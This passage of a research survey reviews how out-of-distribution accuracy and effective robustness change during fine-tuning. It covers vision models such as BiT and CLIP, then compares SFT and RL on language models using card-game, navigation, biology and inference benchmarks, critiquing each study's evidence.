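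Larger and more varied pretraining data also raised the peak. Andreassen and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT, which varied the amount of data but not its source. The peak rose with the number of images up to about 32 million and then levelled off. Every network was pretrained for the same number of steps, which may have kept the largest sets from helping further. Across different datasets, JFT usually gave the highest peak and ImageNet the lowest, but the smallest BiT network had its highest peak after pretraining on ImageNet alone.

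Some BiT networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned directly on CIFAR-10, while others had a second stage of pretraining on the smaller ImageNet set first. The second stage lowered the peak on CIFAR-10.1 by about one percentage point. Training on a narrower dataset can therefore weaken an advantage that only appears during later fine-tuning.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. Andreassen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest images in CIFAR-10, the 5,000 hardest, or 5,000 chosen at random. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness, even when the network started from random weights, but lower ID accuracy than random images. One possible explanation is that CIFAR-10.1, the OOD test, contains more difficult images than CIFAR-10, so training on hard images brings the training data closer to it. Another is that hard images are more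 varied. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and each condition had only one run.

Some pretrained models are above the line before any fine-tuning. Zero-shot evaluation tests a model on a task without training it on examples from that task. CLIP can classify images this way by comparing them with written class names. Andreassen and colleagues evaluated a BiT network pretrained on JFT zero-shot by keeping its original head and matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points below zero-shot CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same, so the effect does not require learning from captions. The result also helps explain why the fine-tuning curves begin near zero. The pretrained features are already useful, but a new head cannot yet use them.

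### Different mistakes at the peak

In the theory of Mania and Sra, models fall near a line if they make similar mistakes and if the shift does not greatly change how common certain groups of examples are. A model above the line must violate at least one condition. Andreassen and colleagues checked both conditions for the largest BiT network, at its peak and after fine-tuning, and for CLIP, with and without a trained linear head.

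Zero-shot CLIP and the BiT network at its peak had higher dominance probabilities than any of the ordinary ImageNet models, which suggests that their mistakes were unusual. By the end of fine-tuning, the BiT network's dominance probabilities resembled those of the ordinary models. The closeness condition held throughout, with 99.8% of the measured groups within the limits. These results support Mania and Sra's untested suspicion that CLIP leaves the line because its mistakes are different.

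However, a model can make unusual mistakes without being above the line. CLIP with a trained linear head had no effective robustness, yet its average dominance probability was slightly higher than that of the fully fine-tuned BiT network, which was about a point above the line. Even if CLIP alone gets many images right, these can be offset by the images that only other models get right.

Andreassen and colleagues also looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet validation images that every ordinary model got wrong. The most accurate of the BiT networks with high effective robustness classified 237 of them (10%) correctly, and zero-shot CLIP classified about 8% correctly. The 237 images came from 198 classes, with no more than three from any class, and the researchers saw no pattern in them.

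They take this as a sign that pretraining on large, varied data changes which images are difficult for a model. The result fits that idea, but 237 images are less than half a percent of the validation set, too few to affect overall accuracy much. Some of them may also have wrong or ambiguous labels. In that case, a "correct" answer would show only that the network makes different mistakes, which is already clear from the dominance probabilities.

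### Replay and the role of forgetting

Forgetting could explain why effective robustness fades during fine-tuning. A network that trains on a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, and the knowledge it loses might be what made it robust. If so, preserving its ability to do the old task should also preserve effective robustness.

Andreassen and colleagues tested this with replay, which mixes examples from the old task into training on the new one. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images. Without replay, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. In the replay runs, the network kept its ImageNet head, gained a second head for CIFAR-10, and trained on 1, 10 or 100 batches of ImageNet images for every CIFAR-10 batch. Replay kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% at the end of fine-tuning, but none of the three mixtures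 preserved more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 than ordinary fine-tuning did.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, because it shows that a network can retain most of its performance on its old task and still return to the line on the new one. The result doesn't rule out a narrower kind of forgetting, in which the network might keep the features it needs for ImageNet photographs while its CIFAR-10 head comes to depend on others. The experiment also used a single small architecture and one pair of test sets.

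The linear-probing runs are stronger evidence against any explanation based on lost features. The pretrained features stayed fixed in these runs, so the final network still had every feature it had at the peak, yet its effective robustness faded. The cause in these runs must be how the head combined the features. The head may first rely on features that work on both test sets, then give more weight to details that mainly help on familiar images. The six smaller networks had about as much effective robustness during linear probing as during full fine-tuning, which suggests that the rise and fall doesn't require changes to the features. Such changes could still add to the loss on other tasks.

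The other attempted remedies also failed:

- Andreassen and colleagues matched the CIFAR-10 classes to those of ImageNet, so that a network could keep its pretrained head. This did not help, with or without replay.
- They penalized changes to that head. A weak penalty cost some ID accuracy without improving effective robustness, and a strong one kept the network from reaching high ID accuracy at all.
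- They gradually removed easy images from the training set, until only 1,000 to 10,000 hard ones remained. This had no visible effect on the final result. When an accurate network trained further on hard images alone, its effective robustness rose but its ID accuracy fell.

### Absolute losses on ImageNet-RIB

Andreassen and colleagues usually began with a new classification head that could not yet distinguish the classes, so OOD accuracy started near chance and had little room to fall. Measuring an absolute loss of OOD accuracy from the start of fine-tuning requires a model that can already do the task.

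Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, used a design of this kind. RIB stands for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark, and it consists of several related but distinct image datasets. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on one dataset and test it on all the others, then repeat this with each dataset in turn as the training set. If there are n datasets, the score for fine-tuning on dataset i is

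RI_i = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (acc_{i,j} − acc_{0,j}).

Here acc_{0,j} is the model's accuracy on dataset j before fine-tuning, and acc_{i,j} is its accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i. For example, if fine-tuning on i lowers accuracy from 70% to 65% on one of two other datasets and from 60% to 45% on the other, the score is −10 points. The model's overall score is the average of these scores over all choices of i.

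Models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, lost more accuracy than models pretrained on less data. Hwang and colleagues report that the models with the richest pretraining data ended up the least robust, so the larger drop cannot be explained only by the fact that these models started out more robust and had more accuracy to lose.

Continual-learning methods, which aim to keep a network from losing old abilities as it learns new ones, helped preserve robustness, so part of the loss depends on how the fine-tuning is done. It is harder to tell which property of the pretraining made some models lose more than others, because LAION-2B differs from collections such as ImageNet in its images and captions as well as its size.

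These results are compatible with the higher peaks that Andreassen and colleagues found after pretraining on more data, because the two studies measure different things. A peak is a model's height above a line partway through a run, while the ImageNet-RIB score compares OOD accuracy at the end of the run with OOD accuracy at the start. A model with a large initial advantage can have both a high peak and a large drop in OOD accuracy.

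The tasks also differ. ImageNet is a broad collection, and ImageNetV2 closely resembles it. In ImageNet-RIB, a model may be trained on one specialized kind of image and tested on quite different kinds. OOD accuracy can therefore keep rising on ImageNetV2 and collapse in ImageNet-RIB without the results contradicting each other.

### When the training data differ

The ImageNet-RIB score compares each model with its own earlier state, so unlike effective robustness, it needs no reference line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows how much the choice of ID test set can matter when measuring effective robustness.

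The paper compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. With ImageNet as the ID test and ImageNetV2 as the OOD test, the YFCC models looked more robust. When held-out YFCC images replaced ImageNet as the ID test, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In both cases, the models that looked more robust were those whose training data did not match the ID test. The mismatch lowered their ID accuracy, which lowered the OOD accuracy that the line predicted for them.

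The proposed solution is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, each measured on data like one of the training sets:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

The weights w_x and w_y and the constant b come from a fit to many models. The fit is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness becomes the difference between a model's actual OOD accuracy and the plane's prediction. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, the plane explained 98.2% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, up from 21.6% for the line.

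The table gives average effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points. All the models in it are CLIP models.

| Training | Using ImageNet accuracy only | Using both ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| YFCC, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| LAION, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.29 | 2.01 |

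Fine-tuning seems to remove several points of effective robustness when it is measured using ImageNet accuracy alone. When both ID accuracies are used, the models have little effective robustness to lose, and the fine-tuned LAION models even score slightly higher.

The rows do not cover the same models before and after fine-tuning, so the differences between them are only a rough guide to the effect of fine-tuning. The averages also obscure large differences between test sets. For the fine-tuned LAION models, effective robustness by the new measure was 7.50 points on ImageNet-Sketch and −2.26 on ObjectNet.

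These results suggest another explanation for the fading of effective robustness. A network pretrained on JFT may recognize objects well in general before it has learned ImageNet's classes and style of photograph. Its ImageNet accuracy is then low for a network of its ability, so its OOD accuracy looks high by comparison. Fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy faster than OOD accuracy, so effective robustness falls even if the network has lost none of its ability.

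The objection is weaker within a single run, where all the checkpoints share the same pretraining, but it still applies because later checkpoints have trained longer on data that match the ID test. The two-test measure cannot easily resolve the objection because it requires knowledge of all the training data and, for JFT, would require a labelled test set from a private collection. It also assumes that the training sets resemble one another more than they resemble the OOD data. The paper recommends it for models with different training data, not as a replacement for the ordinary measure when the data are the same.

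The formula can also change whether effective robustness appears to rise or fall. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses the term to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. In the invented run from the opening section, ID accuracy rose from 75% to 85% and OOD accuracy rose from 66% to 75.2%. The run's distance above the line fell from 3.2 points to zero, but the ratio rose slightly, from 0.880 to 0.885.

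Ponnock found the same disagreement in real models, vision transformers trained to copy a pretrained network's attention patterns (which parts of an image the network connects). The transformers started from random weights, so this was not fine-tuning. Across 15 runs that stopped at different epochs, training length had a correlation of 0.978 with the ratio, but between −0.56 and −0.85 with the distance from a fitted line, depending on which models defined the line. OOD accuracy was rising, but more slowly than the line predicted. The models' ID accuracies ranged only from 82.5% to 89.3%, which is narrow for fitting a line, and Ponnock added the fitted-line check after the main analysis.

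Comparing models with equal ID accuracy avoids the disagreement, because a higher ratio then always means higher OOD accuracy. The central result of Andreassen and colleagues still holds under this comparison. Partway through fine-tuning, a pretrained network is more accurate on the shifted images than an ordinary network with the same ID accuracy, and by the end this advantage mostly disappears on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Their experiments do not show that the network has lost knowledge, or that OOD accuracy falls in a way that would justify stopping early.

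Ponnock also made one such comparison between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. One, with an ID accuracy of 87.10%, was partway through a long schedule, and its learning rate was still falling. The other, at 87.18%, had completed a shorter schedule. The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy was 2.0 percentage points higher for the unfinished run. That is more than the half to one point of noise Ponnock expects for a single pair, but one pair is not enough to tell whether the difference holds more generally.

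## Language models tracked through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, argued that SFT mostly makes a model memorize its training data, while RL teaches rules that carry over to new versions of a task. Later studies that tested many checkpoints confirm that long SFT can lower out-of-distribution accuracy, but they also show that RL's benefit depends heavily on when SFT stops.

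### Two ways to continue from one checkpoint

The main test was a card game called GeneralPoints. The model receives four playing cards and must write an expression that equals 24, using each card's value once. The prompt includes the rule for face cards. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test, where every hand contains at least one of them. With an ace, a three, a king and a six, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is correct under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 is correct under the test rule.

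In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "north", but the OOD test requires "left" or "right". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B briefly with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows OOD accuracy, measured as the share of games solved or navigation steps taken correctly.

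| Task | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The shared starting point makes this a fair test of what further training does. The size of the navigation losses is harder to interpret, because a model that keeps answering "north" when the prompt asks for "left" or "right" scores near zero even if it navigates well. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% therefore does not mean that the model lost its ability to navigate.

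Unlike ordinary SFT, the RL runs also let the model try again after a program checked its answer and reported mistakes. In separate RL runs on the text card game, OOD accuracy rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.48 points with one. To see whether SFT would also benefit, Chu and colleagues trained a model on examples that contained earlier mistakes and the checker's messages, but its OOD accuracy still fell.

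They also found that RL failed in two situations. It made no progress on the original Llama model without any SFT, because the model's rambling answers earned no useful rewards. And when long SFT had reduced a navigation model's OOD accuracy to less than 1%, RL could not restore it.

### An early peak in OOD accuracy

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the text card game with the same Llama model and with Qwen-2.5-7B, testing OOD accuracy throughout SFT. OOD accuracy peaked early, at checkpoint 140 for Llama and 120 for Qwen, then declined while ID accuracy kept rising. In one run, ID accuracy rose from 25% to 76% between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, while OOD accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. This within-run trade-off fits the definition of OOD forgetting.

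The OOD accuracies below come from *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025). This earlier paper by the same group has the same first author and uses the same game and models, so it is not independent support. The numbers in brackets are problems solved, out of 234 in the test set.

| Model | SFT peak | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% (41) | 9.0% (21) | 15.4% (36) |
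| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% (46) | 17.1% (40) | 19.7% (46) |

With 234 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 17% is about 2.5 points. Llama's loss of 20 problems is unlikely to be due to chance, but Qwen's loss of six could easily be noise.

Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores OOD accuracy that the model reached and then lost during SFT. But the evidence that RL falls short of the SFT peak is weak, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. In the Llama run, OOD accuracy averaged 15.6% over the ten checkpoints from 60 to 150, almost the same as the 15.4% after RL, which suggests that RL brought the model back to about its earlier level.

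Much of the early rise came from learning the answer format. At checkpoint 10, about 80% of the model's attempts had an invalid format and it solved no OOD problems. By checkpoint 50, almost every attempt was valid and OOD accuracy was 12.4%. Jin and colleagues attribute the further rise, from 12.4% to 17.5%, to better arithmetic, but that is a gain of only 12 problems.

They report the same general pattern for the navigation task and for a matrix task, in which models learned to compute a matrix's rank and then had to compute a determinant. In both tasks, RL improved on the final SFT checkpoint, but an earlier SFT checkpoint had done better than the RL model.

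### Why loss and accuracy can rise together

Loss is cheaper to measure than accuracy because the model does not have to write out full answers, but it can give a misleading picture of OOD accuracy. In the Llama run, OOD loss rose from 0.43 at checkpoint 30 to 0.77 at checkpoint 140, which would normally suggest that the model was getting worse. Over the same period, OOD accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. (Jin and colleagues label this loss inconsistently, but loss under the training rule was falling towards 0.15, so the rising figures must belong to the changed rule.)

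The loss on each piece of a reference answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that piece. This loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many improvements. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gives each right answer a probability of 0.4. It gets all ten wrong, with an average loss of 0.92. After more training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on five questions and 0.01 on the other five. Accuracy has risen from 0% to 50%, but the average loss has also risen, to 2.36.

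Jin and colleagues think something similar happens in the card game. An answer first lists the values of the cards and then gives the equation. As SFT continues, the model assigns more probability to a king being worth 10, which raises the loss on reference answers where it counts as 13. Meanwhile, its arithmetic improves, so when it converts the cards correctly, it is more likely to find a solution.

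Their error counts support only part of this. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, the share of attempts with wrong numbers stayed between 3% and 8%, with no clear increase, though the model may have become more confident when it made this mistake. Another likely cause is that many hands have several correct solutions. The loss compares the model's output with only one of them, so it rises if the model shifts probability to another.

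After OOD accuracy peaks, ID loss keeps falling and ID accuracy keeps rising, so neither can be used to detect the decline in OOD accuracy.

### A rule that never changed in training

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) independently found evidence of the decline and directly tested its cause. They trained models on the card game with all face cards worth 10, and tested them with face cards worth 5 or 7. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and renamed the moves in the OOD test, so that "1" might mean up. In most cases, OOD accuracy rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B on the card game, which kept some of its OOD accuracy.

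Lin and colleagues built "fake" tests to find out what the failing models were doing. In these tests, the prompt stated the new rule but the scoring followed the old one. On Sokoban, and for a Llama model on the card game, success in the fake tests was close to in-distribution accuracy. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered as if the instructions had not changed.

Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during training. Each Sokoban example used random words for the four directions, and the card game used several values for the face cards, which the prompt always stated. Accuracy on new rules improved greatly, ID accuracy stayed high, and success in the fake tests collapsed.

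This suggests underspecification. When every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the rule without losing ID accuracy. SFT moved the models from reading the rule to ignoring it, although nothing in the task required this. The result also weakens Chu and colleagues' conclusion that SFT itself is the problem. Their more varied examples added mistakes and feedback but kept the same rule in every prompt.

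### When reinforcement learning restores OOD accuracy

Jin and colleagues started RL from many checkpoints in the Llama SFT run. RL raised OOD accuracy only when it started from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, and it also lowered ID accuracy there.

They attribute this range to the rewards the model receives. Their RL method, PPO, makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the reward expected in that situation. If nearly all attempts fail, or nearly all succeed, the advantages carry little information and training becomes unstable. The Llama checkpoints from which RL worked had ID accuracies of roughly 40% to 80%, so their attempts included both successes and failures.

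A second sweep used Qwen-2.5-7B and GRPO, a related method that compares several answers to the same question. The table shows six of the sweep's 16 starting points.

| SFT checkpoint | ID accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
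| 1,200 | 61.1% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

RL raised OOD accuracy when started from each of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when started from each of the three earlier and five later ones. Most of these changes are only a few points and could be noise on their own, but their order is hard to explain by chance.

The sweep supports the view that RL helps only within a limited range, but not the use of ID accuracy to locate that range. For Qwen, RL helped at several checkpoints with ID accuracies of 32% to 35% and did harm at several with 61% to 68%, although the latter accuracies are well inside the range where RL helped Llama. The published ID accuracies after RL are of little use for judging how recovery affects ID accuracy. Eight of the 16 equal the accuracy before RL multiplied by 1.025 and do not correspond to a whole number of correct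 answers out of 234 problems, so they are probably not direct measurements.

In one case, RL alone also badly damaged abilities outside the target subject, mathematics. After 400 steps of GRPO without any SFT, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 33.9% to 15.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety test. Its scores on three mathematics competitions rose slightly.

### What the singular vectors show

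Jin and colleagues also looked for the change inside the network that causes OOD forgetting. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ.

The columns of U and V are the singular vectors, which give directions in the matrix's output and input. Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of the connection between each pair of directions.

The researchers replaced the singular values of the Llama model at the end of SFT with those from the checkpoint where OOD accuracy peaked, and left its singular vectors alone. This had almost no effect on either accuracy. When they replaced the vectors and kept the values, ID accuracy fell sharply and OOD accuracy partly recovered. Qwen's OOD accuracy changed much less. They conclude that forgetting and recovery depend on rotations of the singular vectors.

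The experiment shows less than this suggests. Fine-tuning changed the singular values by at most about 0.005, so Σ was nearly the same at both checkpoints. Putting the old vectors back therefore almost rebuilds the old matrix:

U_peak Σ_end V_peakᵀ ≈ U_peak Σ_peak V_peakᵀ = W_peak.

A model with nearly its old weights will naturally behave much as it did before, whatever caused the forgetting.

Small changes in singular values would also be expected from almost any small update. If training adds ΔW to the weights, singular value i changes by approximately uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are its left and right singular vectors. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 such terms, but ΔW has nearly 17 million entries, so an update with no special structure will mostly rotate the singular vectors.

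The amount of rotation also does not distinguish forgetting from recovery. In the example Jin and colleagues plot, SFT and RL rotated the vectors by nearly the same angles relative to the original model. RL also moved the model's internal representations further from those at the OOD peak, so it can restore OOD accuracy without returning the network to its earlier state.

Replacing only some of the vectors is more informative because it shows where the relevant changes are. In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first ten layers or the last five brought back OOD accuracy, while ID accuracy fell sharply only when the restoration extended to the first 30 layers. This suggests that, at least in Llama, the changes that harmed OOD accuracy were partly separate from those that helped ID accuracy.

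The best test of the rotation hypothesis is to prevent some of the rotation during SFT. Jin and colleagues removed from each update G the part that involves the k strongest directions:

G′ = (I − U_k U_kᵀ) G (I − V_k V_kᵀ).

With protection, OOD accuracy was higher than in ordinary SFT at nine of 12 checkpoints, and ID accuracy was similar late in training. At checkpoint 1,200, OOD accuracy was 7.7% with protection and 4.7% without it, a difference of about seven problems. OOD accuracy had been about 16% early in the run, so protection slowed the decline but did not stop it. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen directions would show whether the benefit depends on protecting the strongest ones or whether any limit on the update helps. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary and say their analysis is not a complete causal account.

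### Tests on other subjects

A card game with a changed rule is an artificial shift. For a wider test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on Open-R1, a public collection of worked reasoning problems, and then used DAPO, an RL method, to train it on mathematics problems. They averaged six mathematics benchmarks for the ID score and six benchmarks of other abilities for the OOD score.

| Benchmark | OOD peak | End of SFT | After RL |
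|---|---|---|---|
| ID average | 59.68 | 62.47 | 62.87 |
| OOD average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| GPQA, science | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| SuperGPQA, specialist knowledge | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |

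The averages show the same pattern of forgetting and recovery, but the OOD peak here is the original model before any SFT. The scores at this peak match those that Jin and colleagues report elsewhere for the untouched model. Unlike in the card game, there was no early rise in OOD accuracy to preserve. These benchmarks also measure different tasks rather than the same task on new data, so the decline is closer to ordinary forgetting than to a failure under distribution shift.

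RL's recovery of the OOD average also hides large differences between benchmarks. The instruction-following score fell by nine points and did not recover, while MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA ended more than four points above the original model. Excluding those two benchmarks, RL recovered less than half of the average loss. The MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests a sample of 70 questions, so the MMLU-Pro gain over the original model may amount to three questions.

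The ID averages understate how much RL improved accuracy in mathematics, because a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is correct. With each attempt scored separately, average accuracy rose from 37.8% at the end of SFT to 43.2% after RL.

The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B followed a similar course. Its OOD average fell from 46.36 to 41.98 during SFT and recovered to 43.57 after RL. On the four benchmarks also used to test RL from different SFT checkpoints, all scores rose when RL began at checkpoint 600 or 1,400, and none rose when it began at 2,400, which again suggests that recovery has a limit.

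Other comparisons of SFT and RL also measure how well models retain abilities outside the target task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT showed a consistent trade-off between gains on the target task and losses on others, while RL improved the target task without noticeable losses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that SFT is more prone to forgetting, but that the amount depends on the source of the training answers. When a Qwen model wrote the answers, a Gemma model trained on them forgot much more than another Qwen model did. The Qwen model trained on those answers even scored higher than the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA.

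SFT can also produce the opposite curve. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Scores on several other subjects first dipped and then rose well above those of the original model. By the end, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. After one epoch, the gains on other subjects were small or negative, so a shorter run would have made it look as if SFT did not transfer.

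Ren and colleagues found that scores tended to be lowest when answers were longest. Early in training, the model wrote long answers that repeatedly explored unproductive paths. Later, its reasoning became shorter and more accurate. However, its resistance to harmful requests got worse, and weaker models benefited much less from the same data.

This result is compatible with the collapse in the card game, where the training answers were short and always followed one rule. It is harder to reconcile with the Open-R1 results, since both groups trained on worked reasoning. But the groups used different base models, and Jin and colleagues list an SFT learning rate one-fiftieth of the one Ren and colleagues used. We cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

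### Models of DNA, RNA and proteins

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, studied SFT and RL under more realistic shifts. They connected small language models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, to existing networks that encode biological data, and trained more than 100 versions on three tasks:

- In the DNA task, the model infers how a genetic variant leads to disease through a molecular pathway. The OOD examples come from pathway networks that are absent from training.
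- In the RNA task, it chooses the most promising drug target for a disease and cell type. The OOD disease is hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer.
- In the protein task, it predicts what a protein does. The OOD proteins come from two species that are absent from training.

OOD accuracy again peaked early when SFT ran for 1 to 32 epochs. On the DNA task, the smaller Qwen model's ID accuracy rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. Its OOD accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell to 68% by epoch 32. In the RNA experiments, OOD accuracy fell by roughly 18 points from its peak. The DNA and RNA results are averages over three seeds, but the protein results come from one seed.

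Training on additional examples was less harmful than repeating the same ones for more epochs. When Fesser and colleagues trained for one epoch and increased the protein data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, ID and OOD scores both rose, although the gains levelled off.

RL generally raised both accuracies when it started from a strong SFT checkpoint. OOD accuracy on the DNA task rose by about five points, and the larger Qwen model gained about 0.08 on the protein task, which is scored from 0 to 1 with penalties for both false and missed predictions. Most of the improvement came in the first few epochs. This is a better outcome than in the Llama card game, where ID accuracy fell somewhat as OOD accuracy recovered. Fesser and colleagues chose their starting checkpoints by validation performance, while Jin and colleagues deliberately included models that long SFT had made highly specialized.

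Fesser and colleagues split eight epochs between SFT and RL in different ways. One to three epochs of SFT followed by RL generally gave the highest OOD accuracy, about 78% on the DNA task. Eight epochs of SFT gave about 71% for the Qwen model, and RL alone also did worse than the mixed schedules. An epoch of RL takes much more computation than an epoch of SFT, so the schedules did not use equal amounts of compute.

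The 78% is also higher than the 73% peak that the same Qwen model reached with SFT alone, which suggests that RL can do more than recover what SFT lost. But the two experiments used training sets of different sizes, so a direct test would compare the mixed schedules with the best early SFT checkpoint trained on the same data.

### Seven OOD test sets at once

An early OOD peak on one test set need not appear on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examined this by tracking two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on seven OOD test sets during fine-tuning. The task was natural language inference, reduced to deciding whether or not one sentence follows from another. The models trained on examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a similar collection based on image captions. The seven OOD tests were the other collection and six more, including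 HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts.

Two OOD accuracies may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve f_d for each OOD test set d, which predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. If s_t is the ID accuracy at checkpoint t and s_t,d the accuracy on test set d, the unexplained part is

e_t,d = s_t,d − f_d(s_t).

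This resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of a collection of other models. The partial correlation between test sets a and b is the ordinary correlation between their unexplained parts across checkpoints:

ρ(a, b) = corr(e_a, e_b).

If a checkpoint does better than expected on one test set, a positive value means that it also tends to do better than expected on the other, and a negative value means that it tends to do worse than expected.

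The signs of the partial correlations followed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not give more consistent results, and neither training collection gave more consistent results than the other. Doing unusually well on one OOD test therefore did not reliably predict doing well on the rest, even among checkpoints of the same model.

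The final accuracies also varied widely between test sets. OPT-30B, trained on SNLI, averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with rearranged words, where guessing gives 50%. During training, the OOD accuracies of OPT models often swung unpredictably. Those of OLMo2 models were much steadier, so fine-tuning a language model does not always produce such swings. The two families differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

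Some of the inconsistent signs may be noise. OPT models stayed close to 50% accuracy on several test sets, so the unexplained parts of their accuracy there are almost entirely chance variation. Neighbouring checkpoints also share most of their training, and two accuracies that drift slowly for unrelated reasons can show a strong correlation of either sign.

The experiments were also small. The main ones used 128 training examples and three runs per model, and results could vary widely between runs. For OLMo2-32B trained on MNLI, accuracy on SNLI averaged 81.8% with a standard deviation of 24.8 points, and even ID accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.0 points. With so few examples, some runs may barely have learned the task. The partial correlations might be more stable after training on all of MNLI, which has more than 400,000 examples, or on tasks other than natural language inference.

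## Experiments that vary training length, optimizer and learning rate

Tracking a run shows when in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy separate, but not whether other settings would have prevented this. To test that, researchers fine-tune the same pretrained weights on the same data, changing one setting, such as the number of epochs, the optimizer or the learning rate, and measure both accuracies again. The results are easiest to interpret when the models have equal ID accuracy, because a setting that improves the model overall usually raises OOD accuracy too.

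### Retraining the last layer on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues looked for an absolute trade-off on Camelyon17, one of the datasets in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds, apparently the same ten whose OOD accuracy varied so widely. They gave each network's last layer new random weights and trained only that layer, using ten seeds and stopping after one to ten epochs. This produced 1,000 linear classifiers (10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 training lengths).

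The ten networks had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Within each network, the retraining seed made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered. In nearly all ten networks, Teney and colleagues found that when they varied the number of epochs, classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

These classifiers covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy. To widen it, the researchers trained more classifiers in groups of 24, adding a diversity term to the usual classification loss:

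L = L_classification + λ L_diversity

L_diversity = Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h), with h = f(x).

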